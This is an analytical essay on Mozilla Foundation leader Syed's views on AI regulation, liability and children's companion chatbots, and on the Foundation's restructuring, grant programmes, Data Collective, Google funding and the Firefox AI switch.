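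Syed's warning about sources of advice is the strongest part of her argument here. Brandusescu and Sieber describe a Paris panel at which OpenAI's head of national security proposed that the US government's AI safety institute work with OpenAI and other private testers. They argue that companies can overpower the public side in such partnerships because the companies know more and have different aims. A government that wants independent advice has to employ people who can test a model themselves. That is expensive, and Syed did not say how the government should pay for it.

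"You're not behind" is less convincing. Governments can pass laws at any time, but companies keep releasing products while officials study them, and products become harder to restrict once schools and employers rely on them. Opponents of regulation could also use her advice to argue for delaying laws without slowing adoption. According to Axios, US Vice President JD Vance also attacked excessive regulation at the summit. He wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, and slowing only lawmaking would give companies what he wanted. Syed would slow adoption as well. Before the 2026 summit in India, she said in a statement published by Mozilla that people need "spaces that slow the conversation down" to ask what they are protecting.

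### Toasters and seatbelts

Syed wants rules for AI. When Hanna asked about people who don't want to build anything and just want technology to work, Syed answered that it isn't fair to tell someone with four jobs that making AI safe is up to them. She gave the example of cars, where people used to fly through windscreens in crashes until, by her account, a professor at Johns Hopkins University did the painstaking research that led to seatbelts and child seats. She also said that toasters exploded in people's faces until product liability law made manufacturers test them.

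These examples suggest that an AI developer should test a product before selling it and pay if a defect hurts someone. They also suggest that safety should be built into the product. Drivers spend a second buckling a seatbelt, and people can use a safe toaster without thinking about safety, but most advice on using chatbots is to check every answer.

Syed simplifies the legal history a little. Product liability gives manufacturers a reason to test by making them pay for injuries, but the requirement to test before sale comes from other rules. Lawmakers who followed her analogy would therefore need both a right to sue and a body that can keep unsafe products off the market. Liability laws for AI have already proved hard to pass in Europe. Brandusescu and Sieber report that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive to make European companies more competitive.

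AI also differs from a toaster in two ways that matter in court. A toaster with a bad wire fails in much the same way in any kitchen, but a chatbot may harm only one user in a thousand, because each has a different conversation with it. A toaster also has one manufacturer, while several companies may contribute to a chatbot. If a developer publishes an open-weight model, a second company retrains it and a third puts it in an app, a court has to decide which of them caused the injury. Holding the original developer responsible for everything could end the free releases that Syed wants to encourage. Holding the company that sells the app responsible would be closer to her examples, since that company decides how to present the model to the public.

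Syed also demands that companies let people leave, through interoperability and data portability. She told Hanna that this conversation "feels hard in the United States" but easy in places where people accept that companies don't run society. On Computer Says Maybe, she said she wants an organisation that builds things to take part in the conversation, because someone making a product that cannot connect to a larger company's system can show lawmakers exactly what is wrong.

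These rules have an advantage over detailed technical standards, because a regulator doesn't need to know how a model works to check whether customers can take their data elsewhere. But the right to leave helps little without a good alternative, which is one reason to want Public AI. The right also does nothing for users who don't want to leave, and some chatbots are good at retaining users.

### Chatbots and human attachment

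Syed generally prefers watching a new technology to banning it, but she makes an exception for chatbots that replace human relationships. When Hanna asked what people should not build at all, Syed said the cases where she would say "absolutely not" often involve human attachment. She recalled that Instagram used to tell people when they had seen everything new, before endless scrolling replaced that message. Social media companies were competing for attention, but she thinks chatbots for loneliness and romance put something deeper at risk, the ability to form attachments at all.

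Syed said that people learn friendship from friction. Friends disagree, one turns out to be wrong, and somebody has to apologise. A chatbot that goes along with whatever a child says gives the child no practice at this. She said that children and preteens, who are still learning attachment, should not be allowed "to go down this pathway".

A year earlier, in October 2025, she had been much less sure about a related subject, people turning to chatbots for therapy. She told Dunn that it was an "authentic struggle" for her and that she had no answers. She wanted everyone to have good mental healthcare but knew that many could not get it. She asked whether a chatbot was better than nothing, and whether it would create an attachment to something that isn't human. She said that not using the technology at all was one option.

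Syed's answers in 2025 and 2026 are consistent, because in 2025 she was talking mainly about treatment that people cannot otherwise get, and in 2026 about how children grow up. An adult who can't afford a therapist may reasonably decide that a chatbot is worth the risk, but a nine-year-old can't make that judgement. Her answers do conflict in the case of a lonely fifteen-year-old who confides in a chatbot because the wait for a counsellor is too long. A ban would protect that teenager from a chatbot that only seems to be a friend, but it might also remove the only support available.

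Syed also likes "relational" technology, which brings people together, and this suggests a way to decide what chatbots should be allowed to do. Her example is the video calls between her two children and her own grandmother, which help them stay close until the family can meet. By that standard, a chatbot could encourage a teenager to talk to a parent or counsellor but should not try to keep the teenager talking to it. A rule based on this would restrict only certain features, such as simulated romance or pleas not to log off, so it would be narrower than the ban she appears to want for younger children.

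She cited no study for her view. She said that the consequences are enormous, but also that nobody fully understands them yet, which would mean the evidence needed to show they are enormous is missing. A survey might find that children who use companion chatbots heavily are lonelier, but lonely children may simply be more likely to seek them out. To tell whether the chatbots cause loneliness, researchers would have to follow the same children for years, and the products would change during that time. Because children cannot repeat their childhood, there is a reasonable case for restricting the products first, provided that lawmakers revisit the rule as results come in.

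Enforcing a ban would be especially awkward for Mozilla, whose manifesto commits it to privacy. A company can keep children out only by checking ages, which usually means collecting more information about everyone. A ban would also miss the small, local models that Syed wants communities to use, since a teenager could turn one into a companion without any company knowing.

### Whether "don't rush" fits a call for stronger rules

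Syed treats ignorance as a reason to act on chatbots for children but as a reason to wait on AI in general. These positions are consistent if the choice depends on the consequences of guessing wrong. A school can cancel its contract for a poor tutoring program, but it cannot give a pupil back the years in which other children were learning to make friends. Children also cannot properly consent to the experiment. Hanna included reversibility and consent in a list of tests that Syed accepted, though Syed did not connect them to her advice on legislation.

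Her advice to wait also fits some kinds of law better than others. Legislators could easily get detailed limits on how developers train models wrong, and those limits would date quickly. They would need much less knowledge of the technology to require outside testing and data portability or to impose liability. If "don't rush" applies mainly to the detailed limits, it is compatible with nearly everything else Syed asks for, but she has not said which laws can go ahead now or what officials would have to understand before passing the rest.

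The Mozilla Foundation, which Syed leads, makes more definite demands in its petition *Add Your Name*. The petition calls for enforceable regulation and rejects self-regulation by companies. It also calls for openness "with safeguards to prevent misuse" and for policies to prevent monopolies, which are much of what Kak and Myers West found missing in Paris. In her interviews, Syed supports regulation and criticises monopolistic companies, but does not discuss each of the petition's demands.

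### Catastrophic risk

Syed took no position on human extinction, loss of control over AI systems or a pause in development, and neither Dunn nor Hanna asked her about them. When she mentioned nuclear and biological weapons and five years of testing, she was discussing the release of ChatGPT, not halting the training of stronger models.

Syed came a little closer to the subject in 2026, when Hanna said the usual story about AI felt oppressive because it left people no choice. Syed added that in that story, those who don't join in are left behind, they won't have a job, "and all of society will end". She was objecting to a story that makes people feel powerless. Someone could share that objection whether they consider the danger remote or take it seriously and want the public to have a say.

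The Paris summit did not prompt Syed to say more on this either. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political scientist Rob Reich says the summit marked a major shift away from risk and safety towards opportunity and national self-interest. Brandusescu and Sieber, by contrast, thought there was too much talk of existential risk. Digital Journal paraphrases Syed's assessment as a warning about unchecked power and about AI developing faster than society can make it serve the public. Her tests of reversibility and foreseeable harm could support strict limits on the most powerful models, but in these interviews she applied them to chatbots and children.

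## What the Mozilla Foundation has cut and built under Syed

On 30 October 2024, four months after taking over, Syed told the Foundation's staff that she was closing its advocacy and global programmes divisions. About 30 percent of the staff lost their jobs. Mozilla would not give an exact number, according to *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (Darmody, 2024). TechCrunch, in a story that Coinlive reposted, put the staff at about 120 before the cuts, which Mozilla did not dispute, so roughly 36 jobs were lost. The Foundation had reported 60 employees in its 2022 tax filings, so it was still bigger after the layoffs than in 2022.

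TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work* quotes Syed writing to staff that a "topsy-turvy, distracting time" required focus and sometimes "saying goodbye to the excellent work that has gotten us this ...". That explanation could justify almost any cut, but she gave a fuller one a year later on Computer Says Maybe. She said activists and researchers had spent a decade showing that technology is political, and she thought they had won that argument. She wanted to bring in artists, designers, developers, parents and teachers and have them build things, not to run "an awareness org" that kept making the same argument.

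Critics thought Mozilla was giving up on advocating for an open internet. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla's open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) reported that the Foundation was shutting down its advocacy programmes completely. It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down* (2024) listed the fellowships, the awards and the annual Mozilla Festival among the cuts. Mozilla's head of communications, Brandon Borrman, replied that advocacy was "still a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that it was "revisiting our approach", according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024).

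It's FOSS was wrong about the fellowships and the festival. The Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offered up to ten people money, coaching and contacts. The festival took place in Barcelona in November 2025 and again in 2026. The Foundation has also run the petition for enforceable AI regulation.

The theme of the 2025 festival was "unlearning". Syed expected "first pancake vibes", because many of the people she wanted there could not get visas or had just lost their funding. Some of the programme was plainly advocacy. In a festival episode of Computer Says Maybe (2025), Paz Peña, a Mozilla fellow who studies data centres in Latin America, said residents had taken governments to court over Google's plans. She said a court in Chile told the government to consider climate change when it assessed a Google data centre in Santiago, and a court in Uruguay ruled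 that officials could not treat a data centre's water use as a corporate secret. The theme of the 2026 festival was "wilding", or loosening rigid systems so that communities and technologies can develop together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sent four staff members, who describe the event in Collings, York and colleagues (2026), *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026*.

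The Foundation's most combative campaign came in September 2026, when it put up posters in New York mocking Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. According to The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026), one said that Zuckerberg's move into eyewear "makes creepers, peepers", referring to people who film strangers with Meta's camera glasses. Other posters showed Mozilla fellows, including Rose Njeri Tunguru, a Kenyan engineer who is building a way for Kenyans to check election results for themselves. The Foundation chose sites near the United Nations during its General Assembly and in neighbourhoods where technology workers live. Ziyaad Bhorat, a Mozilla vice president, said the aim was to dispel the "mythology" that innovation happens in only one way. The contrast between the three men and the fellows reflects Syed's own argument about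 who counts as an innovator, though passers-by may well remember only the joke about Zuckerberg.

So Borrman's denial was accurate, but the critics had noticed a real change. The Foundation still campaigns through events, fellowships and advertising. These can change what people think about technology companies, but they are a poor substitute for specialists who follow one bill or one regulator for years.

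### Product-community fit

Dunn described Mozilla's strategy as making a "reference implementation", a working product that shows a political idea in practice. Syed agreed. She argued that the Foundation can't credibly say developers could get their data differently unless it supplies data that way itself. It then has to tell donors, "I'm building the alternative. Do you want to resource it?" The rebrand in her first year followed the same thinking. She wanted the Foundation to look like a technology company "obsessed with humans", without the pixels common in the industry's branding.

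She judges such products by product-community fit, a term adapted from business. Start-up founders look for product-market fit, the point at which enough customers want a product to support a growing company. A product has product-community fit if it serves the people its makers intended it for, so by that test Syed's dry cleaner succeeds even if it never grows.

She told MIT Solve that the two kinds of fit should be "in balance". She admitted that a company that turns down income because it would harm its community will lose money at first. But AI is making software easier to build and therefore easier to copy, so she expects trust to protect a business the way better technology used to.

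In an application form for its incubator, a programme for young projects, the Mozilla Foundation defines product-community fit a little differently, as finding the users, contributors, mentors and funders who can sustain a project "without compromising values". This definition mainly tests whether a project can survive. A dry cleaner that serves its neighbourhood badly soon loses customers, but a project that lives on grants can satisfy its funders for years while hardly anyone uses it, so the Foundation needs to count users as well as funders.

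### The incubator and Mozilla Studio

The incubator is for projects that have a working prototype but no plan for sustaining it. The Mozilla Foundation argues that plenty of money goes to prototypes and young companies, but little to community technologies that are nearly ready for wide use. The incubator's 2026 group works on AI and democracy. According to Klein (2026), in *Mozilla Is Funding AI That Strengthens Democracy*, ten projects receive $50,000 each for a twelve-month programme, and two of them then receive a further $250,000 each, which brings the total to about $1 million in grants. The projects also receive mentoring, workshops and publicity, and people from any country could apply, according to GFMD's *Mozilla Foundation Incubator Democracy x AI Cohort*.

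Syed said in a Mozilla Foundation statement that it "isn't yet clear" whether AI will become a tool for empowerment or manipulation, and that she wanted projects that use AI to improve democratic participation. Applications closed in March 2026, so the programme cannot finish before spring 2027 and its results cannot be judged yet.

A later group is due to focus on human-scale AI, which Syed described to Hanna as support for people who use small, local, open models to make what their communities need. She did not give a grant size or name any recipients. The idea suits the incubator because a project can achieve something with $50,000 by adapting a free model, while the same sum would cover almost none of the cost of training a leading one.

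The Foundation has also created Mozilla Studio to help projects become lasting organisations. In November 2026 it was still looking for a vice president to run the Studio. According to the notice on Jobmeerkat, the vice president will take over existing projects, including AI projects, and decide which to back, extend, stop or decline. Candidates should know about ordinary grants, recoverable grants (which a project repays if it succeeds) and programme-related investments (loans or investments that a charity makes to further its mission). They should also have worked with cooperatives, public-benefit companies or similar models. These arrangements would let a project grow without selling shares to investors who expect it to become enormous, which Syed sees as the trap in start-up funding. The advertised salary of $284,000 to $431,000 would pay for between five and eight of the incubator's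 $50,000 grants.

### Mozilla Data Collective

Syed's most developed alternative is Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI training data. She told Hanna that it came out of two complaints. Creators said that companies had scraped their work, and that they deserved to be paid and to be able to refuse. Developers said they wanted an easy way to avoid using stolen material.

The Data Collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, previously directed Common Voice, whose recordings anyone may use. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) reports that, as generative AI spread, some of the communities that contributed began to ask who profited from open data. When a community gives its recordings to everyone, the companies with the most computing power can do the most with them. The Data Collective therefore moves away from complete openness by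 letting suppliers set conditions.

The process begins when an organisation or person offers a dataset. Staff review the supplier and the data. They reject copyrighted material if the supplier does not hold the rights, even if the supplier claims "fair use", the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

The supplier keeps ownership of the data and chooses the licence, which can be an existing open licence or a custom one that requires credit, limits use to research or education, or excludes certain regions. For example, the Mozilla Data Collective site lists a collection of newspaper text in Saraiki, a language of Pakistan, under a licence that forbids commercial use. Anyone who wants data has to open an account and accept the terms. Since May 2026, suppliers have also been able to require their approval before each download.

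Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported at the launch that if a supplier charges a fee, the supplier receives all of it and the buyer pays the platform another 5 percent, so a $1,000 dataset costs $1,050. Lewis-Jong told Cullen (2026), in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, that the platform had turned down paid work that would have broken its rules on how to treat data workers and suppliers.

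Syed's example is a dataset of Mandarin speech by people who stutter. Speech recognition often fails them because developers had few recordings of stuttering to train it on. She did not identify the dataset and said only that "we" made it, but a well-documented one shows why control over such data matters. StammerTalk, a grassroots group of Chinese speakers who stutter, worked with researchers to record 50 hours of speech from 72 people, according to *Our Collective Voices*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) then interviewed advocates and surveyed people who stutter in China and the United States about how such data should be collected, used and governed.

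On the Data Collective, a group like StammerTalk could give its recordings free to university researchers, charge a phone company and refuse an employer that wanted to screen job applicants by their speech. But whoever uploads the dataset makes those decisions, so the 72 speakers would have a say only if the group consulted them, perhaps through a cooperative or a trust. The uploader also cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded. Contracts, watermarks and identity checks make misuse riskier, but Lewis-Jong accepts that "none of that gets us to a zero chance of bad actors".

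The catalogue had more than 300 datasets at the launch in November 2025, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025). By May 2026 it had over 600, from more than 190 organisations and in more than 300 languages (Mozilla Foundation, 2026). The Foundation gave the number of users only as "thousands".

The launch announcement promised that suppliers could charge, but paid datasets became available only on 30 July 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*. Pangeanic, a company that provides AI training data, was among the first sellers, so the paid side serves established businesses as well as communities. Lewis-Jong gave Cullen no total for sales in September, and without one outsiders can't tell whether creators are earning much.

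The 5 percent charge also makes it hard for the platform to support itself. The Foundation has committed up to $10 million and had put in $5 million by May. The Data Collective would have to handle $100 million in sales to earn $5 million from its charge. Lewis-Jong said that the charge "just covers our costs", but that would be true only with far more sales or a much smaller budget. A marketplace also doesn't help writers whose websites companies have already scraped. A court or a legislature would still have to address their complaint, the first of the two Syed heard.

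### Whether the Foundation is too small to matter

The Foundation's programmes cost about $30 million a year when Syed arrived, before the layoffs. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to about $740 billion, nearly 25,000 times the annual cost of the Foundation's programmes.

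Syed rejects the comparison. On Computer Says Maybe, she said that if she could attack one idea directly, it would be "that scale is the only way to be successful". When Hanna asked what Syed would like to tell her children in twenty years, Syed said, "We were the underground." She hopes to have created the conditions for many people to build for themselves, rather than one famous product.

Her reply works for many of the projects she funds. Kenyans who want to check an election result do not need a system that also works in Brazil, and 50 hours of speech can be valuable without a data centre. But some small projects depend on large companies for their full effect. Most people who stutter use the speech recognition that came with their phone, so a Mandarin dataset will help them most if the big phone and software companies train on it. The Foundation can make that easier, but the companies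 will decide whether to do it. Syed's larger aim is to stop a few companies from setting the general direction of AI, and successful small projects cannot do that by themselves.

### Money from Google

Most of Mozilla's money comes from Google, one of the companies whose power it wants to balance. Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. In May 2025, Eric Muhlheim, the Mozilla Corporation's chief financial officer, testified in the US government's monopoly case against Google. He said that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85 percent of that came from the Google deal, which works out to roughly three-quarters of the total. He warned that losing the payments would force deep cuts.

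Firefox's earnings go to the Corporation, which has passed part of its income to the Foundation in return for the use of Mozilla's trademarks. A new nonprofit, Mozilla.org, has been fully operational since June 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on the reorganisation. Mozilla.org allocates resources and manages the brand across the group, so the Foundation's share of Firefox's earnings depends partly on an organisation Syed does not lead.

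When Dunn asked about funding, Syed talked about donors and did not mention Google. She said that foundations, family offices and wealthy individuals were responding well to her strategy, and that some who had made fortunes from technology were asking themselves, "are we Dr. Frankenstein?" New donors would make the Foundation less dependent on Google, but some of their money would come from the same industry.

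There is little sign that Google's payments have silenced the Foundation. One of its fellows criticised Google's data centres by name on a festival stage. But the New York posters targeted the founders of Meta and Amazon and the head of Tesla, and The News International mentions nobody from Google among the targets. That may be chance, since Google's current leaders are less famous and harder to caricature. The financial danger is easier to establish than any influence on what the Foundation says, because the Corporation would have far less to share if Google stopped paying.

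### The Firefox switch

Syed says people should be able to refuse AI, and she cites Firefox as a product that lets them. "You can say choice, but you have to build it in," she told Hanna, referring to what she called its "AI kill switch". The Corporation added the switch in February 2026. One setting blocks the browser's AI features, including those that arrive in later updates, and users can also choose to keep some of them.

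Many users had objected by then. In December 2025 the Corporation's new chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo, announced that Firefox would become an AI browser, though he promised that people could easily turn the AI off. Some users did not want AI in the browser at all, and others wanted it to stay off until they asked for it. An off switch would not address an older complaint about Mozilla's priorities. Darmody reports that the Corporation laid off about 60 people in early 2024 as it scaled back some products to concentrate on AI in Firefox. It's FOSS argued later that year that Mozilla should have put the browser before its side projects.

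In August 2026 the head of Firefox told Moore (2026), in *Striking the right balance starts with recognising that every user has different*, that people want different things from a browser. That is a fair reason to offer a switch for AI, but it does not settle whether AI should be on by default. If it were off, some people would never discover useful features such as translation that runs on their own computer. At present it is on, so people who object have to find the control in the settings.

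Syed blames social media companies for design choices that steer people who never think about them, and a default is one such choice. Defaults matter enough that Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox, even though anyone can change it in a few seconds.
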